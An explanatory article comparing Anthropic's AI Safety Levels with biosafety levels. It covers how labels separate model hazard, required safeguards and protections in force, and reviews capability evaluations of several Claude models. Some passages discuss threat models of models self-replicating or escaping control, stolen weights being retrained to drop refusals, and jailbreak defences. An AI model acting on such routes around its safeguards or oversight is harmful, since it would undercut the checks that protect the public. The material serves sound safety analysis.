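# What an AI safety level label says about a model's hazard and its safeguards

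## What biosafety levels and AI safety levels classify

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are a numbered scale for matching the safeguards around an AI model to the harm the model could help cause. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the scale in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The idea comes from laboratory biosafety, where a virologist might work at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3).

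The phrase "an ASL-3 model" can mean that the model has dangerous abilities, that its developer ought to protect it to a certain standard, or that the developer already does. Each can be true without the others. Biosafety uses one scale for organisms and another for laboratory work, whereas Anthropic began with a single scale for both the model and its safeguards.

### Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them

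A language model's abilities emerge from training on a very large body of text, and a developer finds out what a new model can do in biology or computer security mainly by testing it. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophes, meaning damage on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic saw two ways this could happen. Someone might deliberately misuse a model, for example to build a biological weapon. Or a model might become able to copy itself and operate without human help, and then act against its developers' wishes even though nobody intended any harm.

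Anthropic judged how dangerous a model was by comparing it with the information sources people already had. It found that Claude 2, its model at the time, gave some information relevant to catastrophic misuse, but that this information was either available through a search engine or too unreliable to raise the danger much. It drew the next line, called a capability threshold, at a model that would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already allow. Anthropic also counted abilities that someone could add after training, through further training, extra tools or better prompts, for less than 1 per cent of the training cost, so a model that failed a test in its original form could still reach the threshold.

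The deployment standard is the part of an ASL that covers misuse by users. To limit such misuse, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (programs that scan prompts and answers for harmful content) and restricts the access of people who abuse it. For ASL-3, Anthropic also promised to limit use by its own staff, respond to jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals) within a set time, and have hired experts attack the system intensively before release.

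These safeguards help little if someone steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A thief can run the copy without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. The security standard covers this kind of theft. At ASL-2 it meant secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and access only for staff whose jobs required it. At ASL-3 the aim was to make theft unlikely by criminals and other non-state attackers, and possible for states only at significant expense. In 2023 Anthropic called these "containment" measures and also intended them to guard against a model escaping by itself during internal use. A company's classifiers can be much stronger than its security, so a single number for "the safeguards" may not describe both accurately.

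### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists in the United States sort organisms that infect people into four risk groups. The definitions appear in *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from an older edition of the main American biosafety manual. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, but prevention or treatment may exist. Risk Group 4 agents also cause serious or lethal disease, but prevention or treatment usually doesn't exist, and they endanger the community as well as the individual.

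A biosafety level describes how laboratory work is done. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Biosafety FAQs* applies the levels to "projects or activities", and each level combines practices, safety equipment and building design. BSL-1 work takes place on an ordinary laboratory bench with a sink for washing hands. BSL-2 adds a physical containment device, typically a ventilated cabinet. A BSL-3 laboratory has self-closing double doors and sealed openings in its walls, and at BSL-4 people wear positive-pressure suits and leave through a chemical shower. These details come from Virginia Tech's guide *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels*, which also warns that the level is "not a designation, or synonym, for the organism(s) being used".

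According to CDC and NIH, a laboratory first assesses the agent and provisionally chooses a biosafety level. It then assesses the procedure, including the agent's concentration and volume, whether anyone will use needles or animals, and whether the work will produce an aerosol of fine droplets. After that, it settles the level and any extra precautions, checks the skill of the staff and the state of the equipment, and takes the plan to a biosafety professional and the institution's biosafety committee. The procedure can matter a great deal, even though it doesn't change the organism's risk group. In experiments that CDC and NIH cite, a sonic homogeniser, a machine that breaks up material with sound, produced about 200 times as much aerosol at maximum aeration as at minimum.

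An agent's risk group number still often matches its biosafety level. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* describes handling Risk Group 2 agents at BSL-2 as the usual pattern, but adds that laboratories can safely handle some Risk Group 3 agents at BSL-2 under certain conditions.

Laboratories typically handle HIV at a lower biosafety level than its risk group would suggest, so the level alone understates how dangerous the virus is. NIH places HIV in Risk Group 3 because the disease is lethal without treatment, but the University of Alabama at Birmingham lists it among the agents that its researchers typically handle in a BSL-2 facility. The special doors and airflow of BSL-3 exist largely to prevent airborne infection, while HIV spreads through blood and other body fluids, so needles and splashes are the main concern. For some HIV work, Vanderbilt University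 Medical Center asks for BSL-2 with enhanced practices, which laboratories often call "BSL-2+".

Official guidance can give a pathogen's risk group when the reader needs its biosafety level. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Assessment and Containment*, an archived page from about 2005, includes a question about the biosafety levels that the American guidelines recommended for influenza viruses and for SARS-CoV, the coronavirus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. NIH gave both a risk group and a biosafety level for influenza, but only a risk group, Risk Group 2, for coronaviruses. Under a separate question, it referred readers to the World Health Organization for containment advice. A laboratory manager could not have set up a room for SARS work from the risk group alone.

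NIH (2025) began overhauling American biosafety rules in September 2025. In August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the NIH Guidelines, the genetic engineering rules that bind institutions it funds. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH (2026) had scheduled the final version for fall 2026. The new policy is to take effect six months after the final version is published, so the old Guidelines stay in force until late April 2027 at the earliest. CDC's manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, remains advisory.

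The draft keeps risk groups separate from biosafety levels. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) calls them "related but not equivalent" and explains that work with a Risk Group 3 agent may belong at BSL-3, below it or above it, depending on the manipulation and any genetic changes. NIH also asks commenters whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for modified organisms. The draft would give risk groups a new role in determining who can approve lower containment. At present, a local committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers containment for any project. According to NIH's table of changes (2026), the committee could decide alone for Risk Group 2 agents, but a first request involving Risk Group 3 or 4 would still go to NIH.

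### One number for the model and its safeguards

Anthropic described its scale as "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels. Its 2023 policy listed each ASL as a row in a table, with one column for dangerous capabilities and two for containment and deployment measures. The same number therefore covered both hazard and safeguards, which biosafety classifies separately as risk groups and biosafety levels. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures, as BSL-N does, but that it was "colloquially useful" to apply the number to a model as well. An "ASL-3 model" was one with capabilities that called for ASL-3 measures but not yet ASL-4 measures. Anthropic classified Claude 2 as ASL-2 in this sense.

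The shorthand is harmless as long as the developer is sure what its model can do and has every matching safeguard in place. Even in 2023, neither condition was certain to hold. Anthropic noted in the ASL-3 row that it was still preparing the measures, so the number then stood for a standard the company could not yet meet. ASL-4 was still undefined, and Anthropic promised to define its capabilities and warning signs before training any ASL-3 model. It acknowledged the contrast with biosafety, whose highest levels concern pathogens that already exist.

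A biosafety committee assigns a level to a project, so the same virus can be handled at BSL-2 in one room and BSL-3 in another. Anthropic instead assigned a level to the model as a whole.

A risk group or a 2023 ASL can change even if the organism or model stays the same. Risk groups depend partly on whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Anthropic likewise assessed a model against a baseline of existing defences and available information, so a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attack improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available anyway. The one exception was that other companies' language models could not count towards the baseline, since otherwise each developer could point to its rivals' dangerous models to excuse its own.

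Anthropic redefined "AI safety level" in October 2024 so that the numbers referred only to safeguards, and it narrowed the term's use again in 2026. Some writers still use the older meaning, so readers have to work out whether a label refers to a model's hazard or its safeguards.

### Capability finding, required standard, protection in force

The capability finding states whether the developer ruled out that the model had crossed a threshold, could not rule it out, or concluded that the model had crossed it. "Could not rule it out" needs its own category because a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. In biosafety, for example, laboratory animals infected with *Francisella tularensis* or *Coxiella burnetii* rarely infect their cagemates, yet both bacteria have caused many infections among laboratory workers. CDC and NIH therefore warn that a lack of transmission between caged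 animals does not rule out hazard. Similarly, a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not find a way to draw it out.

The required standard is the set of safeguards that the developer's policy calls for, given the finding. It can be stricter than the proven hazard requires. In precautionary classification, a developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold may apply the higher standard without finding that it has, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. CDC and NIH similarly advise laboratories to consider additional safeguards while information is lacking, and to get experimental data before relaxing containment for a newly weakened strain.

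The protection in force is the set of safeguards the developer has applied to the model on a given date. Determining it requires evidence about the classifiers that are running and the computers that hold the weights, because the policy describes what safeguards should be in place.

Suppose a company following an ASL-type policy releases a model called Heron on 1 April. Tests of whether Heron could help with biological weapons were ambiguous, so the company adopts ASL-3 as a precaution. The classifiers are ready on release day, but the security work takes until June. In September, better tests rule out that Heron has reached the threshold, and the company leaves the stronger safeguards running.

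| Date | Capability finding | Required standard | Protection in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Threshold not ruled out | ASL-3 | ASL-3 deployment, ASL-2 security |
| 1 June | Threshold not ruled out | ASL-3 | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| 1 September | Threshold ruled out | ASL-2 | ASL-3 deployment and security |

A journalist who called Heron "an ASL-3 model" in April would have been right about the required standard. But the phrase would have misled readers who took it to mean that the company had found Heron dangerous, and customers who assumed that the weights had ASL-3 security. By September, the phrase would correctly describe only Heron's protection, which now exceeds the requirement.

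The table also depends on the first column being filled in honestly. If the company had dismissed the ambiguous results in April and recorded the threshold as ruled out, the required standard would have been ASL-2, and Heron's security would have matched it. That would be under-classification, which means placing a model in a lower class than the evidence supports. Someone would have to go back to the test results to find the error, because comparing Heron's safeguards with its required standard would not reveal it. Laboratories and AI companies both have a motive to under-classify, because safeguards cost money and slow the work. CDC and NIH concede that excessive precautions add expense for little gain and can tempt people to get around them, but they also warn that harm is more likely when a laboratory underestimates the risk.

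## Telling which meaning a safety-level statement carries

A reader can work out what "an ASL-3 model" means in a given sentence from the date someone assigned the label, the version of the RSP in force on that date, and the noun and verb around the label. The reader needs the date first because Anthropic redefined the term in 2024 and narrowed it in 2026.

### Dating the statement

Anthropic lists the versions and their effective dates on a page last updated on 2 December 2026. Version 3.4 is still current.

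| Versions | In force from | What "ASL" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safeguards, and informally also the models that need them |
| 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 15 October 2024, 31 March 2025, 14 May 2025 | Safeguards only |
| 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 | 24 February, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May, 8 July 2026 | The safeguards that existing models have at present |

The meaning of a safety-level statement depends on when the model was classified, which can be years before the article was written. A 2026 newspaper article that mentions Anthropic's ASL-2 rating of Claude 2, for example, is describing a decision made under version 1.0. Reference works can also list more than one date. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, gives 19 September 2023 as the date of proposal and 15 October 2024 as the date of enactment. Those are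 the effective dates of versions 1.0 and 2.0, but the text in the entry is version 2.0. A reader who went by the earlier date would apply the wrong definition.

Small revisions can matter too. In version 2.2, Anthropic kept the meaning of "ASL" but amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 Security Standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A claim to meet the standard therefore covered fewer attackers after 14 May 2025 than before.

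### Models and measures in version 1.0

In 2023 Anthropic used the term in both senses within a few pages. Its list of initial commitments describes ASL-2 as "security and safety measures". The next item describes ASL-3 as "a set of dangerous capabilities we think could arise in near-future models", together with the measures for containing and deploying such models. Two pages later, ASL-2 means "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe".

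A model could qualify as ASL-3 either by raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing an early ability to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for this ability at a 50 per cent overall success rate on a list of test tasks.

Anthropic divided the ASL-3 measures into containment measures (hardened security) and deployment measures ("strong misuse prevention measures"). The containment measures were due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, but the deployment measures were due only before it deployed one. So even if the company kept every promise, an unreleased "ASL-3 model" might not yet have had ASL-3 deployment measures.

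In a text from this period, the noun after the label usually shows which meaning applies. "ASL-3 model" refers to the model's capability level, and "ASL-3 containment" refers to security. "ASL-3" alone could mean either, so the reader has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

### The redefinition of October 2024

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, records that "ASL" now refers to groups of technical and operational safeguards, whereas it "previously also referred to models". Anthropic said it made this change so it could target safeguards at specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories".

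Under version 1.0, a single dangerous ability made the whole model ASL-3 and triggered the full set of ASL-3 measures. In version 2.0, Anthropic tied each capability threshold to its own required safeguards. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons needed both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. A model that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher needed at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, but the policy did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard for it. Calling both "ASL-3 models" would hide that difference.

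The revision could also change a model's label even if the model and its test results stayed the same. In September 2023, a model that passed half of the self-replication tasks would have been an ASL-3 model. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that self-replication abilities at the level it first considered would not require the ASL-3 standard. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that would prompt further testing and speed up work on stronger safeguards.

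The glossary in version 2.0 describes the ASL-3 Standard as the safeguards required "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". That wording includes models classified as a precaution, so the statement "this model requires the ASL-3 Standard" is true of both a model with proven dangerous abilities and one with inconclusive test results.

Since version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, some thresholds have had their own numbers, which are easy to confuse with ASLs. In version 2.2 (2025), the CBRN-3 threshold requires the ASL-3 standards. AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, also requires one of them, the ASL-3 Security Standard, along with a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, with version 2.2 in force, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI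 R&D-4, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The announcement was a finding about the model's capabilities, and the "4" did not refer to ASL-4.

### Old usage in later versions

Five months after the redefinition, Anthropic again used ASLs to grade models. In the changelog for version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, the company wrote that it would no longer promise to define the next level's tests "by the time we develop ASL-N models". The policy's glossary by then defined an ASL as a standard for safeguards, so strictly speaking a model could not be ASL-N. The lapse is understandable because the entry restates a promise from 2023 in the language used then.

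"ASL-N models" can still mean either models whose capabilities merit the ASL-N safeguards, as in version 1.0, or models to which Anthropic applies those safeguards. Only the second reading clearly fits a model under ASL-3 purely as a precaution. The phrase also appears in the policy of July 2026 because Anthropic reprints old changelog entries in each new version. Its appearance there doesn't show that Anthropic still classifies models this way.

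### The narrower use since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 as version 3.0. Appendix B, new in that version, keeps ASLs for "present levels of risk mitigations", meaning the mitigations Anthropic maintains for existing models. Anthropic stopped using ASLs to define what future capabilities will need, because it had come to find fixed lists of controls too rigid. The appendix has the same wording in version 3.4, and the changelog entries since 3.0 record no change to ASLs.

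The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, shows the new usage. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". These include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls for trusted users whom it exempts from the classifiers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic may change the specifics, but it promises measures at least as robust. For models that could help expert teams make novel weapons, it promises protections "at least as strong" as these, over a wider range of uses.

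The table has no ASL-4. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected its next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4 standards, and left the details to a future update. The new policy instead describes the arguments for safety that a developer should be able to make. It mentions "RAND SL4", but that is a security level on the research organisation RAND's separate scale. An article from late 2026 that calls a model "ASL-4" is therefore using a classification that isn't in the current policy. The writer may be extending the older scale or confusing it with another one.

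### Reading the noun and the verb

Once the version is clear, the noun shows whether the label applies to a model, a standard or a set of safeguards. The table covers the most confusing phrases.

| Phrase | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "ASL-3 model" | Before 15 October 2024, that the model's capabilities merit ASL-3 measures. Since then the policy has not defined the phrase, and the writer often means that ASL-3 safeguards apply. | Whether Anthropic found that the model had crossed a threshold or merely could not rule it out; whether the safeguards are running |
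| "ASL-3 Standard" | That a benchmark for safeguards exists, with a deployment part and a security part | Whether a particular model has to meet it, and whether it does |
| "ASL-3 protections" | In version 3, the safeguards that Anthropic maintains for existing models | What the model can do; which exact controls are running on a given date |
| "ASL-3 risks" | That there is a hazard of the kind that ASL-3 safeguards address | Which hazard; whether this model poses it; whether the writer means the risk before or after safeguards |
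| "deployed under ASL-3" | That ASL-3 safeguards apply to a model in use | Whether this includes security; which customers have exemptions; whether the reason was a finding or a precaution |

"ASL-3 risks" is the hardest of these to interpret, because a risk depends on both the model and its safeguards. The phrase might mean the harm a model could do without its safeguards or the harm that remains likely with them in place, and the two can differ greatly.

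The verb usually shows whether the sentence describes a requirement or a fact. When Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that all its models "must meet" the ASL-2 standards, it was describing a requirement. A company that writes "has implemented" or "maintains" is claiming that the safeguards are in place. The policy allows for safeguards to be required before they are in place. In versions 2.0 and 2.2, Anthropic promised to reduce the interim risk if it could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed.

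Readers can easily miss the future tense in a long technical description. Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published an account of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards in four layers: access controls, classifiers that scan conversations in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a process for detecting and fixing jailbreaks. It introduced them as "non-binding descriptions" of its plans, but a customer who skimmed the page could easily have concluded that the safeguards were already running.

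In the same account, Anthropic wrote that many of the ASL-3 security controls were already in place and were strengthening its existing ASL-2 security. A company can therefore truthfully claim to have adopted "ASL-3 security measures" before it meets the ASL-3 Security Standard, which depends on the security programme as a whole.

### Statements by outside writers

AGORA summarises version 2.0 in a sentence that begins "Requires ASL-2 standards for current models, with ASL-3 for higher-risk capabilities". The verb "requires" shows that the sentence is about required standards. But "standards" appears only once, and a reader who doesn't carry it over to the second half could think the sentence describes "ASL-3 capabilities", as under the 2023 grading. AGORA gives CBRN weapons and autonomous research as examples of higher-risk capabilities. The summary is right that both call for ASL-3 safeguards,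 but it omits that autonomous research calls for only the security half at minimum. It also gives no information about which protections were in force.

Many news reports describe capability and protection without using a level. The headline of Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) adds "with some safeguards". "Powerful" refers to capability and "some safeguards" to protection, but neither identifies a threshold or a standard. Inferring an ASL number from them would be a mistake. Anthropic had previously restricted access because of the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities. The thresholds in version 3.1 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but have no separate entry for cyber attacks. The changelog for version 3.3, which was in force when Reuters published in June 2026, does not list one being added.

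Some reports use the word "level" for something other than an ASL. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the "risk level" for one threat model, an account of how harm might come about, from "very low" to "low". This level is Anthropic's estimate of how great the risk is, not a class of safeguards, and the rise does not correspond to a step up the ASL scale. The threat model numbers also need checking against the original, because SC Media describes Threat Model 1 as covering catastrophes such as help with biological weapons, whereas "Autonomy threat model 1" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is misalignment in high-stakes settings.

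A low estimate of risk does not rule out a dangerous capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". If a journalist reported only that "METR agrees the models are low-risk", the report would be accurate about the risk, but readers could wrongly infer that METR had ruled out the capability.

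A statement that a threshold has been met may also be about a company rather than a model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic reported "a determination that we have met this threshold". The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. The day before, in its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. "Anthropic has met the threshold" would accurately summarize the filing, but replacing "Anthropic" with "Mythos 5.2" would contradict the company's own assessment.

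A company's actions can also be an unreliable guide to a model's safety level. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Under version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic had committed to pause or delay whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant ASL, so a pause in 2023 might have indicated that a model needed safeguards the company lacked. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause even when the RSP does not require it. The November 2026 pause is therefore weak evidence about whether the models had crossed any threshold, and it does not show that they needed more than ASL-3 protections.

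## Finding what was concluded about the model's capabilities

Once a reader knows which version of the policy a label belongs to, they can look for the capability finding behind it. The finding can't be inferred from the label alone, because ASL-3 covers precautionary cases as well as proven ones. Each finding also concerns a single threshold, and a model can be well below one threshold but close to another.

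### The possible findings and where they appear

| Finding | What the developer concluded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The model is far enough below the threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 and CBRN-3 |
| Not ruled out | The evidence does not settle whether the model is below or above | Claude Opus 4 and CBRN-3 |
| Crossed | The model has the ability that the threshold describes | As of September 2026, none for Anthropic's weapons thresholds |
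| Not assessed | The developer did not run the full tests, or its policy sets no threshold | Claude Opus 4 and cyber attacks |

The main place to look is the system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability reports whenever it deployed a model. The full reports go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes. If Anthropic kept a model private or released it only to a few users, it expected to share the details with the US government instead, so an outsider might find nothing about it.

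Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives a shorter summary for each model, which is a quick way to find out whether Anthropic ran the full tests. It didn't run them for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. Because Sonnet 4.6 was no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran automated tests, compared the two models and gave Sonnet 4.6 the same ASL-3 safeguards. The label on Sonnet 4.6 therefore depends on what Anthropic had concluded about Opus 4.6.

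A finding can also cover less than the threshold's name suggests. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in May 2025 Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological ones. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to keep assessing cyber attack risks but set no threshold for them. An ASL-3 label from that period therefore includes no finding about hacking skills, although Anthropic did test Opus 4's.

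### Acting as though a threshold were crossed

Under Version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was safe enough for ordinary safeguards. It began with a preliminary assessment of whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model qualified if its results on risk-relevant tests improved at least as much as they would from four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Otherwise Anthropic didn't need to test further, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order more testing.

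A model that qualified went on to a comprehensive assessment, where Anthropic had to make a case with four parts:

- It had to identify the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse the model.
- It needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the skills for them.
- It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, even from a version without safety training.
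- It had to forecast, informally, whether the results would improve before the next round of tests.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case succeeded. If it did, the model would stay at ASL-2. If it didn't, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards, and test the model again to confirm that it did not need ASL-4.

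This procedure never requires anyone to find that the model is dangerous. Suppose two companies follow the rule and train equally capable models. One company's model plainly fails a difficult, realistic test, so the company can rule out that the model has reached the threshold and stay at ASL-2. The other company has only a quiz that every recent model passes, so it can't rule this out and has to adopt ASL-3.

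Anthropic expected such cases, and warned in a footnote that for "a substantial period" models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold, yet the company still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. But the policy's summary of when Anthropic may deploy a model lists only two situations. Either the model is far enough below the thresholds, or its capabilities "have surpassed" one and the safeguards are in place. A model given safeguards as a precaution has to go under the second, so a literal reader would think it had crossed a threshold.

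### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the rule to apply ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was CBRN-3, which concerns help with weapons for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Under the policy, Anthropic considers a person who has funding, up to a year to spend and no specialist knowledge at the start. It compares what that person could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic keeps its list of the abilities that would count confidential, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

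The decision to use stronger safeguards came partly before the results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, for ASL-2, but had seen some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It decided to protect the next model to become its most advanced more strongly, even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them through use.

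Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the tests. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, where a poor score shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in evaluations, where a good score shows that it has crossed it. Most of the tests were rule-out evaluations, because rule-in ones are harder to run and typically need human participants.

In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 ± 13 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 ± 13 per cent. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and 5 or more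 would add significant risk.

Opus 4's uplift was therefore within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out CBRN-3. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same score for Opus 4 would have given an uplift of about 2.9. The trial also had little chance of showing that the model had reached CBRN-3, because with the control group at 25 per cent, even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4. Every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic noted that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill.

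| Evaluation | Line set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
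| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Not reached |

The results were mixed. In the long virology tasks, a model worked alone through the steps of acquiring a pathogen, including design and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one task and between the rule-out and rule-in lines on the other. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the 33 weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Both new models beat the experts on the image questions, but so had Sonnet 3.7, so that test could no longer distinguish a worrying model from an acceptable one.

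Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

The rule also required Anthropic to rule out the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. The evidence on this threshold was more consistent. An outside expert found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 at helping devise new weapons, and every model scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

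Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It called the use of ASL-3 "precautionary" and "provisional", and said in its announcement that it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

One heading in the system card appears to contradict this. It reads "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard", but in the text Anthropic explains that it had not determined whether the model needed those safeguards. The policy required ASL-3 because Anthropic had not ruled out that the model's capabilities made it necessary. A reader who sees only the heading may wrongly conclude that Anthropic had found the model capable enough to need ASL-3.

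Even careful writers can conflate a model's safeguards with a finding about its capabilities. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, describes the ASL-3 protections as a "threshold" for models that can significantly help amateurs obtain such weapons. It then quotes Anthropic's explanation that applying the protections was precautionary. Someone who read only the description would assume that Opus 4 had this ability.

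### Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2 because it judged that the model's relevant abilities had not improved enough to need a higher level. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70, close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53. Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

The findings do differ, but the evidence for Sonnet 4 is less clear-cut than the two labels suggest. The model scored above 0.50 on both virology tasks, in the range where a model needs additional evaluation under Anthropic's criteria. Anthropic noted that these scores were below the rule-in line, but they were also above the rule-out line. The participants in the planning trial had also used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

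In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. The virology scores don't support a claim that strong. Overall, the tests make it plausible that Sonnet 4 was below CBRN-3, mainly because people who used it did little better than people who had used its predecessor. But this was a judgement about mixed results, and a stricter reader could have concluded that CBRN-3 was "not ruled out" for Sonnet 4 as well.

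### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026. It concluded that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but this was the hardest finding to reach.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that little of this finding came from benchmarks. The model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could have ruled the threshold out on scores alone, so the company relied on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, according to Anthropic's summary on the Transparency Hub.

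METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey, which Anthropic's February risk report also used as evidence. According to the review, five of the 16 respondents had at first given an answer that implied a higher chance. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40 per cent chance would have given the same answer as one who saw none.

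METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. It based this largely on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation during the model's months in public use. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate by itself. The finding was probably correct, but Anthropic's summary makes the evidence for it look stronger than it was.

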